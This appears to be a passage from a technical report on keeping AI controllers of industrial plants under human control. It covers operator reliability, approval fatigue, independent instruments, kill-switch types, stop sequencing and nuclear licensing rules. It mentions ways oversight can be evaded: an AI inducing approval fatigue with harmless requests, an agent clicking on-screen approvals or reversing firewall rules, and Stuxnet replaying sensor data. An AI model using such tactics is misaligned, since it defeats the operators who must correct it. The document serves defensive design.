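Bridges and colleagues allow a failure probability of 0.1 for a human response, without further calculation, if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, does not depend on other people in an emergency, and can see whether the action worked. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, sets a threshold at the same level. If a plant claims that an alarm and its operator reduce the risk by more than a factor of 10, the whole chain from sensor to valve has to meet the standard for protection systems. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave alarms no credit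 for reducing risk, while others credited them with a factor of up to 100.

At full steam, the vessel's operator has 8.5 minutes to prevent damage, which is too little time to qualify for the 0.1 probability of failure. With the 55% limit, the operator has 34 minutes and could qualify. The single-channel trip was expected to fail when needed about once in 460 years, so an operator who catches nine of every ten such failures would reduce that to about once in 4,600 years.

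This only works if the operator and the trip don't fail together. The alarm needs a thermometer that neither the AI nor the trip uses, and the operator needs a way to stop the steam if both automatic valves stick. Bridges and colleagues also give an operator no credit for correcting a problem that the same operator caused, since whatever led to the first mistake, such as fatigue, may still be present. So if an operator approves a bad target from the supervising AI, the safeguard against it has to be someone else or the trip.

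### Authority that lapses unless a person renews it

Human supervision works only while someone is present, so several older machines stop unless a person keeps doing something. An industrial robot's teaching unit has a three-position enabling switch, and the robot can move only while a person holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person might do either.

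Many trains have a vigilance device, which the driver has to respond to at intervals, often about once a minute. If the driver doesn't respond, a warning sounds, and a few seconds later the brakes come on.

A pedal that the driver only has to hold down is less reliable. In January 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. Releasing the pedal should have applied the brakes, but the weight of his legs apparently kept it down. The train derailed at high speed, killing seven people, including the driver.

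An AI controller can have a timed authorisation that works like the leases between machines, except that a person renews it. The renewal interval depends on how much harm the AI could do before the authorisation expires. Suppose the operator collapses just after renewing, and the AI immediately opens the valve to its 55% limit when the temperature is 90 °C. To avoid a trip, the valve has to be closed by the time the temperature reaches 114 °C, 24 minutes later. An interval of 20 minutes with a 2-minute warning gives a peak of 90 + 22 + 6 = 118 °C.

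Without the valve limit, the whole allowance would be 6 minutes. A 4-minute interval and a 1-minute warning would fit within that, but the operator would have to renew 120 times in an eight-hour shift instead of 24.

An operator who presses an approval button 120 times a shift will soon do it without looking. Software companies have the same problem with approval prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue. An AI could cause it without any attacker by sending an operator fifty harmless requests before a dangerous one.

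Renewing approval for the vessel can require some evidence that the operator is paying attention. For example, the operator could read a separate thermometer and type in the value every two hours, and simply press a button for the renewals in between. If the reading were required every 20 minutes, which would be safer in theory, operators would probably start copying the last number. The button should be physical and wired to the arbiter, because an AI agent with access to the operator's computer could click a button on the screen.

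When the authorisation runs out, the fallback controller can take over the valve and hold the vessel at 90 °C while an alarm calls a second person. The plant shouldn't stop at once, because operators would tape down the button if pressing it late shut down production. If nobody answers within another 10 minutes, the steam should shut off, because no human is supervising the fallback controller either. An operator who was only late can reauthorise the AI after checking the vessel.

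### People are poor monitors of reliable machines

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks they do worst. Designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, then expect the same operators to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person can't keep watching a display where little happens for much more than half an hour. Operators also have to judge the decisions of a machine that the company installed because the machine makes better decisions than they do. They usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than before, despite having had less practice.

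Recent experiments support part of this argument. Most of them concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. In 2025, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how accurately people interpreted X-ray images before and after they saw an AI's verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong. The drop among students was 9.6 points.

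If an AI is right nine times in ten, these figures would mean an average gain of 11.6 points, which is excellent for a diagnostic aid. But an operator is there to catch the AI's errors, and when the AI was wrong, its verdict made people less accurate than they had been on their own. Adding an AI adviser could therefore improve a plant's decisions overall while making its operators worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

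An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
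|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the best group still went wrong more than half the time. The AI was simulated, and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong, far more than a plant would accept. Rarer errors might be even harder to notice, though the experiment didn't test this.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result, while all four of the others tested experts on tasks from their own field. A trained operator on a familiar vessel may therefore do better than the mammogram figures suggest, but it would be unwise to assume so without testing.

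Refusing a new target for the vessel should also take no more clicks than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people need a way to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. Without one, an operator who refuses a target of 95 °C may have to refuse it again every 15 minutes until they give in.

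There is less evidence from control rooms. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Filtering out less important alarms made little difference to how they handled two simpler faults. In the hardest one, where a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms, the group with filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors and kept the reactor from overheating for longer. A supervising AI that adds dozens of false alarms a day would have the opposite effect to filtering.

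### Keeping the ability to run the plant by hand

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) similarly describes how, as automation becomes more robust, people become less aware of the situation and less likely to take manual control when they should. Operators therefore need more deliberate practice as the vessel's AI improves.

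Running the real vessel by hand for an hour or two a month, with the trip active and the fallback ready, keeps operators familiar with how slowly it responds to steam. This practice can't safely include a stuck valve or a false reading, so operators need a simulator for those. Bridges and colleagues want every operator on every shift to train on each response, including the people who cover for holidays and illness.

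They also want plants to keep drill data that support the failure probability they claim. To show with 95% confidence that operators fail less than one time in ten, a plant needs 29 drills in a row without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. With ten operators and one drill each a year, that takes almost three years. If there is one failure, the plant needs 46 drills in total. Plants should time each drill from the alarm until the steam valve closes, and run some drills at night without warning.

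### Readings that do not pass through the AI

Even a well-trained operator can be helpless if the display is misleading. In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, but a control room light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. *Bring Buttons Back* (2026) uses the accident as an example of an interface that hid the reactor's state from its operators.

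The misleading display at Three Mile Island was an accident of design, but Stuxnet misled operators deliberately. This malicious software, discovered in 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to the security analyst Ralph Langner, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings from the controllers, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise in the centrifuges. The plant looked normal to the operators, and the controllers' own protective logic did not trigger because it received the same false readings.

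More attentive operators would probably not have helped, because every reading they had came through the compromised controllers. A pressure gauge wired separately from those controllers could have shown the difference between the reported and actual pressure.

An AI controller can cause a similar problem with no attacker involved. If the supervising AI writes the summary on the operator's main screen and estimates the temperature from a faulty model, the operator sees the AI's mistake presented as a measurement. The vessel's operators should have at least three indications that no AI can alter: the temperature, the true position of the valve and the flow of steam. A dial thermometer and a hard-wired panel meter are enough. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, including human senses.

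Operators won't trust these instruments in an emergency unless they use them regularly. Typing in the reading from a separate thermometer every two hours, as part of the renewal, gives them a reason to use them and can also reveal a slow drift between the two thermometers before it becomes dangerous.

### Signs that oversight has become nominal

A plant can have an operator, an approval screen and a stop button and still run unsupervised. Its records usually contain signs of this, though most of these signs also have an innocent explanation.

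| Sign in the records | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Operators approve nearly 100% of requests | The AI makes good requests | Plant some bad requests |
| Approvals take 3 seconds | The request is short and familiar | Compare with the time needed to read it |
| Nobody has intervened for months | Nothing has gone wrong | Look for cases where the fallback or the trip acted first |
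| No manual running for months | The AI has been reliable | Run an unannounced drill |

The easiest check is to compare approval time with reading time. At 240 words a minute, a 200-word explanation takes about 50 seconds to read. If the median approval takes 3 seconds, most operators aren't reading it. The plant should shorten the explanation if operators don't need it to judge the request; otherwise, these quick approvals provide no useful oversight.

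Planted errors are the clearest test of whether an operator is paying attention to requests. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes measuring how often people correct deliberately flawed AI suggestions and how long they spend checking. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used this approach with clinicians in a simulated hospital ward, where some of the AI's treatment recommendations were unsafe. On the vessel, an engineer could insert a request for a target of 98 °C once or twice a month, with the gate set to discard it if the operator approves it. An operator who approves 99% of real requests but refuses nine out of ten planted ones is probably paying attention.

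*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. These users seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the whole task. Operators who approve everything and never interrupt are more likely to have stopped checking.

If a shift approves most of the planted requests or fails its drills, the plant should stop counting that shift's operators as a safeguard. Without them, the expected interval between failed trips falls from 4,600 years back to 460, and the AI should have a narrower range, or no authority on that shift, until the operators pass again.

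## Stop functions and safe states

A shift that fails its drills can still run the vessel without the AI. People use the term "kill switch" for three different actions, one of which is taking away the AI's authority.

An authority stop removes the AI's ability to command equipment, while the plant keeps running under the fallback controller or manual control. A process stop brings the process to a safe state. A computer shutdown turns off the machines that run the AI.

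| | What it cuts on the vessel | What keeps running | Who should be able to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority stop | Every AI's commands, at the arbiter | The vessel, and possibly the AI's calculations | Any operator, alone |
| Process stop | The steam, at the second valve | Thermometers, displays, ventilation and the trip | Any operator, and anyone standing beside the vessel |
| Computer shutdown | Power to the AI's computers | The vessel, if an authority stop came first | The engineers who look after the computers |

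Choosing the wrong stop can be dangerous. If the AI's last command was "open to 100%" and someone turns off its computer, the valve stays wide open until another controller takes charge. If the valve itself has stuck open, an authority stop doesn't help because the fallback uses the same valve, so only a process stop works.

CISA advises plants to decide in advance how they would bypass or replace an AI system, and to write this into their safety and incident procedures. It also recommends thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, so an authority stop does not always have to wait for a person.

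### Cutting the command path at the plant

Google's cooling system shows how an authority stop can work when the AI runs off site, in the cloud. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, DeepMind's version of the announcement, Gamble and Gao (2018) write that operators could leave AI mode at any time. Control then passed smoothly to the rules already on site, and nobody had to stop the neural networks.

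Stopping the model itself would have been slower and less certain. If a vendor hosts the vessel's supervising AI, the operator has to reach the vendor, whose staff have to confirm who is calling, then find and stop every copy of the model that serves this plant. Many server systems automatically restart a program that stops. Other customers may also depend on the same model, which gives the vendor a reason to hesitate. If all this takes 15 minutes, it is too slow to save the vessel when the trip fails at full steam.

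A relay on the command line at the plant works even if the internet connection is down, and regardless of how many copies of the model exist. Engineers can test it by watching the valve.

Opening a relay isolates a system more reliably than changing network settings. *CI Fortify* (2026), cyber-security guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners abroad, calls physical isolation the most effective protection. It describes separation by network settings alone as minimally effective and suitable only as an interim measure. An AI agent with a network administrator's account could reverse a firewall rule, but it couldn't close a relay it has no connection to.

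A cut at the plant must block every path to the equipment, including any remote account that the vendor keeps for emergencies. It does not stop the AI from acting elsewhere, such as by sending instructions to staff or changing settings at another site. Stopping those actions may require a computer shutdown, which can wait until the vessel is safe.

### Stop categories and the emergency stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. *Stop Categories*, from a manual by the robot manufacturer Universal Robots, gives the three categories in the middle column below. The right-hand column is only an analogy, because the standard covers machinery, not heated vessels.

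| Category | What happens to the power | Equivalent on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | The electromagnet loses its current and a spring shuts the steam valve |
| 1 | It stays on for a controlled stop, then goes off | A stirrer keeps turning until the vessel has cooled, then loses power |
| 2 | It stays on during and after a controlled stop | The controller shuts the valve and stays ready to reopen it |

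Schneider Electric explains that the choice of stop category depends on the machine's risk assessment and what the machine has to do. Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary by the sensor maker wenglor.

Category 0 isn't always the safest stop, because removing the power doesn't always stop the motion. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* points out that a motor without power coasts to a halt, and outside forces can keep it moving. The vessel also keeps warming for a while after the steam stops. Category 1 may stop a heavy rotating machine faster because the motor can brake itself while it still has power.

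ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), numbered ISO 13850, sets further rules for an emergency stop. A single human action must trigger the stop, and it must override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not impair other protection, such as fire suppression. No start command may work until a person deliberately resets the stop, and the reset must not restart the machine.

ISO also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other safeguards, never a replacement, because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. Process engineers assume that even a well-prepared operator fails one time in ten, so having an emergency stop beside the vessel doesn't justify removing the automatic trip.

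The standard also requires that nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing the button. Designers must work out those consequences, and any shutdown sequence, in advance. This is difficult or impossible for some facilities, and the standard excludes machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### Stopping the vessel's controllers in order

Suppose the vessel is at 100 °C under full steam, and the operator no longer trusts its AI controllers.

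The operator might stop the supervising AI first because it is senior. The subordinate AI would then keep its last target. If that target was wrong, the subordinate would keep applying it to the vessel while the screen showed the supervising AI as off. If the subordinate was faulty, the operator would have removed a controller that could have overruled it. Unless the run-time monitor intervenes, an operator who takes four more minutes to notice would cut the steam at 116 °C, and the temperature would keep rising towards 122 °C, past the trip point.

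Stopping the subordinate AI first can also fail. Its standby cannot distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash, so it takes over about half a second later and continues to command full steam. The operator may see no sign of this on the temperature chart.

The following order avoids both problems:

1. The operator presses one button, which breaks a circuit to the arbiter and to the device that grants leases. The device refuses every new lease, so no standby can take over.
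2. At the same moment, the arbiter rejects commands from all AI controllers and gives the valve to the fallback.
3. The arbiter notifies the AI controllers and any helper programs that they have lost their authority. The stop works even if these messages never arrive.
4. The operator checks the temperature, valve position and steam flow on instruments that no AI can alter. If the vessel keeps heating, the operator uses the process stop.
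5. Engineers save the logs and then, if necessary, shut down the AI's computers.

The fallback should start with the valve 40% open, which normally holds the vessel steady, and aim for 90 °C, a target that engineers chose beforehand. With these settings, the vessel should peak at about 106 °C. The bumpless transfer used in an ordinary takeover would start the fallback at the valve's current position, which is fully open and which the operator wants to change. The fallback should not reuse the supervising AI's last target either, because that target may be part of the problem.

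The two failures lead to three requirements.

**The stop has to reach every AI controller.** The European Union's Machinery Regulation similarly requires that, when machines work together, a stop control can stop all related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous. Engineers may still want a separate switch for each AI during maintenance, but turning off the supervising AI should also transfer control of the valve to the fallback, so that the shutdown doesn't give the subordinate AI more freedom.

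*Safety of machinery*, iTeh Standards' summary of ISO 13850, uses "span of control" to mean the equipment that a button stops, which can be a section, a whole machine or a group of machines. The span of the vessel's authority stop is all the vessel's AI controllers and nothing else, so the stop should not affect the fallback, the trip or the operator's displays.

**The stop has to prevent a standby controller from taking over.** A standby that does so has in effect received a start command, which ISO 13850 forbids after a stop. The same applies when server software restarts the AI, or when a supervising AI launches a replacement for a subordinate that has stopped responding.

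**Only a person can end the stop.** If the arbiter keeps the stop as a value in its memory, a brief power cut could erase it and return control to the AI. The Machinery Regulation requires that machines not start unexpectedly when power fails or returns. A button that latches mechanically stays down through a power cut. Releasing it should allow a restart but not trigger one. The operator can then return the valve to the subordinate AI with a fixed target, watch it for a while, and reconnect the supervising AI last.

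### Facilities with no immediate safe state

The vessel is safe once it is cold and has no steam. Some facilities have no equivalent that they can reach quickly.

| Facility | Effect of stopping everything at once | What has to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Supply and demand no longer match, and a blackout can spread | Generators, their speed governors and the protective relays |
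| Water supply | Pressure drops, and dirty water can leak into the pipes | Pumps and disinfection |
| Hospital power | Ventilators and operating theatres lose their supply | Batteries, standby generators and the switches that connect them |
| Nuclear reactor | The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops | Cooling, and the power for it |

By a standard approximation, a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 190 megawatts just after shutdown, 30 an hour later and 13 after a day. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the process stop worked, and the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled the power supply for their cooling, so the plant couldn't maintain the safe state, and all three cores melted.

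In these facilities, the practical stop is an authority stop that leaves simpler controllers or people in charge. How fast it can happen depends on how long the process can safely run with nobody in control. Suppose a water company has twelve pumping stations under AI control and two operators, who each need ten minutes to take over a station by hand, so the whole transfer takes an hour. If the water towers hold three hours' supply, the company can cut off every AI at once and have two hours to spare. With only 20 minutes' supply, it has to transfer the stations a few at a time or install automatic fallbacks. A power grid has almost no such reserve, so its fallbacks have to be running before anyone cuts off the AI.

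Staged withdrawal for the pumping stations could go like this:

1. Freeze the AI's targets and limits.
2. Transfer one station to its fallback and watch it for ten minutes.
3. Transfer the others, beginning with those where a bad command would do the most harm.
4. Cut every remaining command path from the AI, but keep the readings flowing to the operators.
5. Shut down the AI's computers if there is a reason to.

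Transferring control in stages leaves a faulty AI with part of its authority until step 4. But the first transfer may reveal a fault in the fallbacks while eleven stations still have a working controller, so a staged transfer makes the most sense when the operators only suspect that the AI is faulty. If it is already sending harmful commands, they may have to accept the risks of cutting it off everywhere at once.

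The Australian Signals Directorate describes a comparable plan for defending a fictitious electricity transmission company against intruders. The company first blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, and then every link between the business and control networks. Next, it cuts the less important links to neighbouring control systems and finally isolates its vital systems completely. It defines the trigger for each step beforehand. Under the guidance, stages are acceptable only if they end in total isolation. This is a good rule for AI controllers too, because a plan that never reaches step 4 leaves the AI with some authority.

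Isolation can also remove services that the operators need. The guidance lists shared login and time services among common dependencies. If the vessel's operators log in through the company network, cutting that network could lock them out of their screens. If the clocks drift apart, a display that blanks old readings may also blank current ones.

In *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks plants to identify the data flows whose loss would be unsafe. A one-way link can keep such a flow open while all other connections are cut, though staff may need to check that the values stay in the expected range.

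A plant may have to stay in this state for a long time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate vital systems for three months without interrupting critical services. Few plants that have cut staff because of AI could run by hand for that long, so the fallback controllers have to be good enough for ordinary production.

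### Needless stops and missed ones

Operators rarely know for certain that an AI has failed. Whether they should stop it on suspicion depends on how much harm could come from stopping a working AI compared with leaving a failed one running.

Suppose that an authority stop costs €500 in extra steam and staff time, and a process stop costs €20,000 in lost production. Damage to the vessel costs €2 million. If a failing AI holds the valve open and nobody intervenes, the trip stops production 99.56% of the time and fails the other 0.44%. The expected cost of doing nothing is then

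0.9956 × €20,000 + 0.0044 × €2,000,000 ≈ €28,700

An authority stop is worthwhile when the probability that the AI is failing is above about 1.7% (500 / 28,700).

| Illustrative figures | Trip working | Trip bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the AI is failing and nobody stops it | €28,700 | €2,000,000 |
| An authority stop beats doing nothing if p is above | 1.7% | 0.025% |
| A process stop beats doing nothing if p is above | 70% | 1% |

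Operators should use an authority stop, which takes control of the valve away from the AI, even if they think the chance of a fault is only one in fifty. Ten needless authority stops a year would cost €5,000, less than a fifth of the cost of one missed failure. A process stop needs much stronger evidence as long as the trip works and the fallback can hold the vessel. If the fallback can't hold it, or the valve has stuck, the operators have to choose between a process stop and doing nothing.

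The calculation leaves out injuries, and including them would lower all the thresholds. It also ignores the wear from each process stop and the possibility that the fallback is faulty too. For a large plant, the calculation would have to include the effects of a stop on other units. For example, if thirty vessels shut their steam valves together, the boiler that supplies them could trip.

Operators shouldn't do this arithmetic during an emergency. Engineers can do it beforehand and turn it into an instruction such as "if in doubt, take the valve away from the AI". Managers then have to accept the needless stops this causes, because an operator who is reprimanded for a €500 stop will probably wait longer next time.

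### Misuse of the stop

Anyone with access to a stop function can misuse it. On the night of 15 April 2007, a contractor's computer specialist entered a data centre at the California ISO, which runs most of the state's electricity grid. He used his own security access, broke the glass seal over an emergency power button and pressed it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). Operators could not communicate with the western energy market for two hours.

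California ISO (2007) reported that grid control and customers' supply were unaffected because its systems were redundant enough that no single action could disrupt the grid. The markets were working by 3 a.m. and all the computers by 6 a.m. Control Global's *From Brian Mast...a clear non-cyber power attack on Cal-ISO* puts the cost at about $14,000 and says the repair took 20 technicians about seven hours.

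The glass could prevent an accidental press but not a deliberate one. Data Center Knowledge reports that the man pleaded guilty and that his employer had warned several days before the incident that he should no longer have access. In the Los Angeles Times' *Alleged saboteur of power grid gained access despite warning*, a state official blamed either the procedures or how people had carried them out. Removing his access promptly would have prevented the incident without making the button harder for everyone else to use.

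Stronger guards can make an emergency stop harder to reach. The European Commission advises that a protective collar around the button must not do this, and that a full collar is in principle unacceptable.

A two-person rule, under which a second person has to confirm the stop, would prevent misuse by someone acting alone. But on the vessel it could cost too much time. Suppose an alarm sounds at 100 °C under full steam with the trip out of action, and the operator decides to stop after 5 minutes. Acting alone, the operator limits the peak to 126 °C. If a second person takes another 4 minutes to arrive, the peak is

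100 + (9 × 4) + 6 = 142 °C

and the vessel is damaged. At night there may be no second person at all. A two-person rule would also conflict with ISO 13850, which requires a single human action to be enough.

Requiring two people makes more sense for the reset, where a delay only reduces production, and for any action that would cut power to a hospital or a district. One person should still be able to remove an AI's authority over that power supply, provided a working fallback takes over.

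An alarm can provide some of the protection that a second person would, without the delay. The NCSC recommends the highest level of alarm whenever anyone tries to use an emergency account that bypasses normal security. Similarly, pressing the vessel's stop could immediately alert the shift manager, who would find out why the operator pressed it.

Intruders are a bigger concern if the stop works over a network. With one stolen password, an intruder could shut down thirty vessels at once, or trigger so many false stops that staff disconnect the function. A remote stop should therefore only remove the AI's authority, and the process stop should be a wired button on site. Even a remote authority stop could help an intruder who wants the plant under manual control when few operators are present, so it needs a ready fallback.

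### Testing the stop as far as the valve

An end-to-end test of a stop button starts with a person pressing it and ends with a measurement at the valve or in the steam pipe. A test that ends with a light on the operator's screen shows only that the signal reached the screen.

| Test on the vessel | What to measure | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Press the authority stop during normal running | Time until the valve follows the fallback | Under one second |
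| Send a command from every AI, standby and helper account | Valve position | No movement |
| Turn the arbiter off and on during the stop | Which controller has the valve | Still the fallback |
| Press the process stop | Steam flow after the second valve | Zero, not just "valve closed" on the screen |
| Release the buttons | Valve positions and AI authority | No change until an operator acts |

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together as a test, because testing only some of them can miss a dependency. It also advises keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan, since isolation might cut off access to a computer that holds the only copy.

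If operators run the vessel by hand every month for practice, they can begin each session by pressing the authority stop, which tests it twelve times a year with almost no extra work. Engineers should repeat the full set of tests after they retrain an AI, add an account or change the network.

Testing the process stop interrupts production, so plants often do it only during a planned shutdown. Between shutdowns, they can move the valve part of the way and back, which shows that the stem hasn't seized but not that the valve closes tightly. Suppose this monthly test finds 60% of dangerous faults and a yearly full test finds the rest. With the failure rate from the trip calculation, one fault per million hours, the average probability that the stop fails when needed is

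0.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 730 / 2 + 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0020

This is less than half the 0.0044 for yearly tests alone. But the vessel's process stop and its trip close the same valve, so a seized valve disables both. The steam line also needs a valve that a person can close by hand, and the tests should include it.

Plants should also measure the time to manual control, which runs from the decision to stop until an operator is holding the vessel between 80 and 100 °C without the AI. The slowest result matters more than the average, because a crew with a median of 3 minutes might still take 9 minutes one night. If the trip had also failed at full steam, that would be half a minute too late to prevent damage.

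Published measurements are scarce. Gamble and Gao describe the return to on-site rules as seamless but give no switching times or test results. The few figures from the California ISO case come from an emergency, not a planned test. About twelve hours after pressing the button, the same man emailed a threat. The California ISO moved grid operations to its second control centre "within minutes" while about 500 employees left the headquarters. That transfer was between two staffed control rooms with working computers, so it is weak evidence of how quickly operators could take over from an AI that had been running their plant for months.

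## Laws, licences and responsibility

General safety law requires plant owners to control their hazards, whatever equipment they use. Far fewer laws cover who or what may command that equipment, or whether people must be able to take back control. The strictest of these apply to nuclear reactors, and several of the newest have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
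|---|---|---|
| US reactor licence conditions, 10 CFR 50.54(i) and (j) | Holders of conventional US reactor licences | In force |
| Part 53 | US reactor owners who choose this licensing route | In force since 29 April 2026 |
| Part 57 | Owners of small, low-risk US reactors who choose it | Proposed on 1 May 2026, with no sign of a final rule by late November |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of certain AI systems | Apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 |
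| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Users of certain AI systems in critical infrastructure | In force since April 2025 |
| Joint guidance on AI in industrial control | Nobody | Voluntary, published in December 2025 |

### Licensed operators at American reactors

Two conditions in American reactor licences determine who may run the reactor. Under 10 CFR 50.54(i), the licence holder may let only licensed operators manipulate the controls, with narrow exceptions such as supervised training. The controls are the devices that directly affect the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away. Condition (j) covers other equipment that may affect power or reactivity, such as a valve in the steam system. People may operate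 this equipment only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator who is present at the controls.

Both conditions allow automation. Many pressurised-water reactors have a system that moves the control rods automatically while a licensed operator watches and can switch to manual. The NRC has approved that system as part of the reactor's design, and it would have to do the same for an AI controller that moved the rods.

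Condition (j) is useful on a site with several controllers because it requires one person to consent to anything that may change the reactor's power, whichever part of the plant it comes from. This works for occasional changes, but if an AI adjusted the steam demand every 10 seconds, the operator could realistically consent only to a range of values. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 57 proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), the existing conditions don't allow load following, in which a reactor changes its output automatically in response to outside signals.

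The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down. It did so in March 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. They were licensed and at their posts, but nobody was watching the reactor. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

In the summer, the NRC also issued a separate 553-page proposal to change its reactor licensing rules. Patel (2026) says in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that it may be the agency's most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation.

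### What Part 57 would change for operators

Part 57 would create a faster licensing route for microreactors and other reactors that can do little harm outside their sites. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* gives the two conditions for using it. An accident must not expose a person at the site boundary to more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) of radiation, and the reactor may contain no more than 10 metric tons of thorium, uranium and plutonium.

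The proposal divides these plants into two classes. At an operator-dependent facility, people have to act to keep the dose within that limit, so the NRC would examine and license each operator individually. At an operator-independent facility, the design keeps the dose within the limit without operator action. Operators there would hold a general licence, which covers anyone in the job who completes the plant's training and examinations. They wouldn't need a medical examination, and the plant would send their names to the NRC once a year.

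In both classes, only licensed people could manipulate the controls, except for supervised trainees and some fuel handling. The design would have to let the licensed people start a reactor shutdown immediately "from their location". *Proposed Part 57*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, lists off-site and autonomous operation among the features applicants may include, so that location may be far from the reactor. A shutdown command sent from off site has to cross a communications link, so the plant would also need something on site that acts when the link fails.

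The display requirements would address the problem of the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island by giving operators a direct indication of whether relief and safety valves are open. They would also require an automatic indication when a safety system is bypassed.

Part 57 would require less human involvement than condition (j) does for equipment other than the controls. A licensed operator would have to be monitoring the plant while someone used this equipment, but the text no longer mentions the operator's consent.

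During load following, even this monitoring requirement would not apply. The plant could follow outside signals if at least one of the following could immediately refuse a demand that might challenge safe operation or that the equipment could not meet:

- an automatic protection system, set to act earlier than the reactor's ordinary protection,
- an automated control system,
- a licensed operator.

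Any one of these is enough, so the rule would not require a person who can refuse a demand. The plant would still need the staff in its approved staffing plan and a way for them to shut down the reactor.

Suppose a data centre's AI system requests more power from a microreactor while one of the reactor's pumps is out of service, and the reactor's control system rejects the request. This arrangement is sound if the data centre's AI can't change the control system's limits. But the load-following paragraph doesn't require separate systems for rejecting demands and carrying them out. If one learned controller did both, a single error in its model could lead it to accept a demand it should have rejected.

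Two other provisions would help keep people in charge. Only a qualified person could approve an emergency departure from the licence conditions. The owner of an operator-independent plant would have to make sure the plant never came to rely on operators to stay within the dose limit. The plant would no longer meet this condition if the owner added an AI controller whose mistakes a person had to correct to stay within that limit.

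### Support, doubts and status

Supporters of Part 57 argue that rules written for large plants impose costs on small ones without making them safer. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says in POWER Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* that investors will go elsewhere if regulation is too uncertain. The NRC estimates savings of $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion, depending on the discount rate, and hopes to issue operating licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application. The Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports the general approach, points out in its commentary *Part 57* that research and university reactors have long had lighter rules because their hazards are smaller.

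The same commentary is more cautious about remote and autonomous operation, which changes how people detect, diagnose and correct faults and may remove some human errors but introduce others. The Breakthrough Institute wants the NRC to explain what would replace full-time resident inspectors and how an owner would show throughout a plant's life that operator action is still unnecessary.

These questions matter because an operator-independent plant has fewer people on site to notice that its safety case no longer holds. The NRC plans targeted inspections instead of resident inspectors, and it is short of experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told Congress in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". He was speaking about the agency in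 general, not about Part 57.

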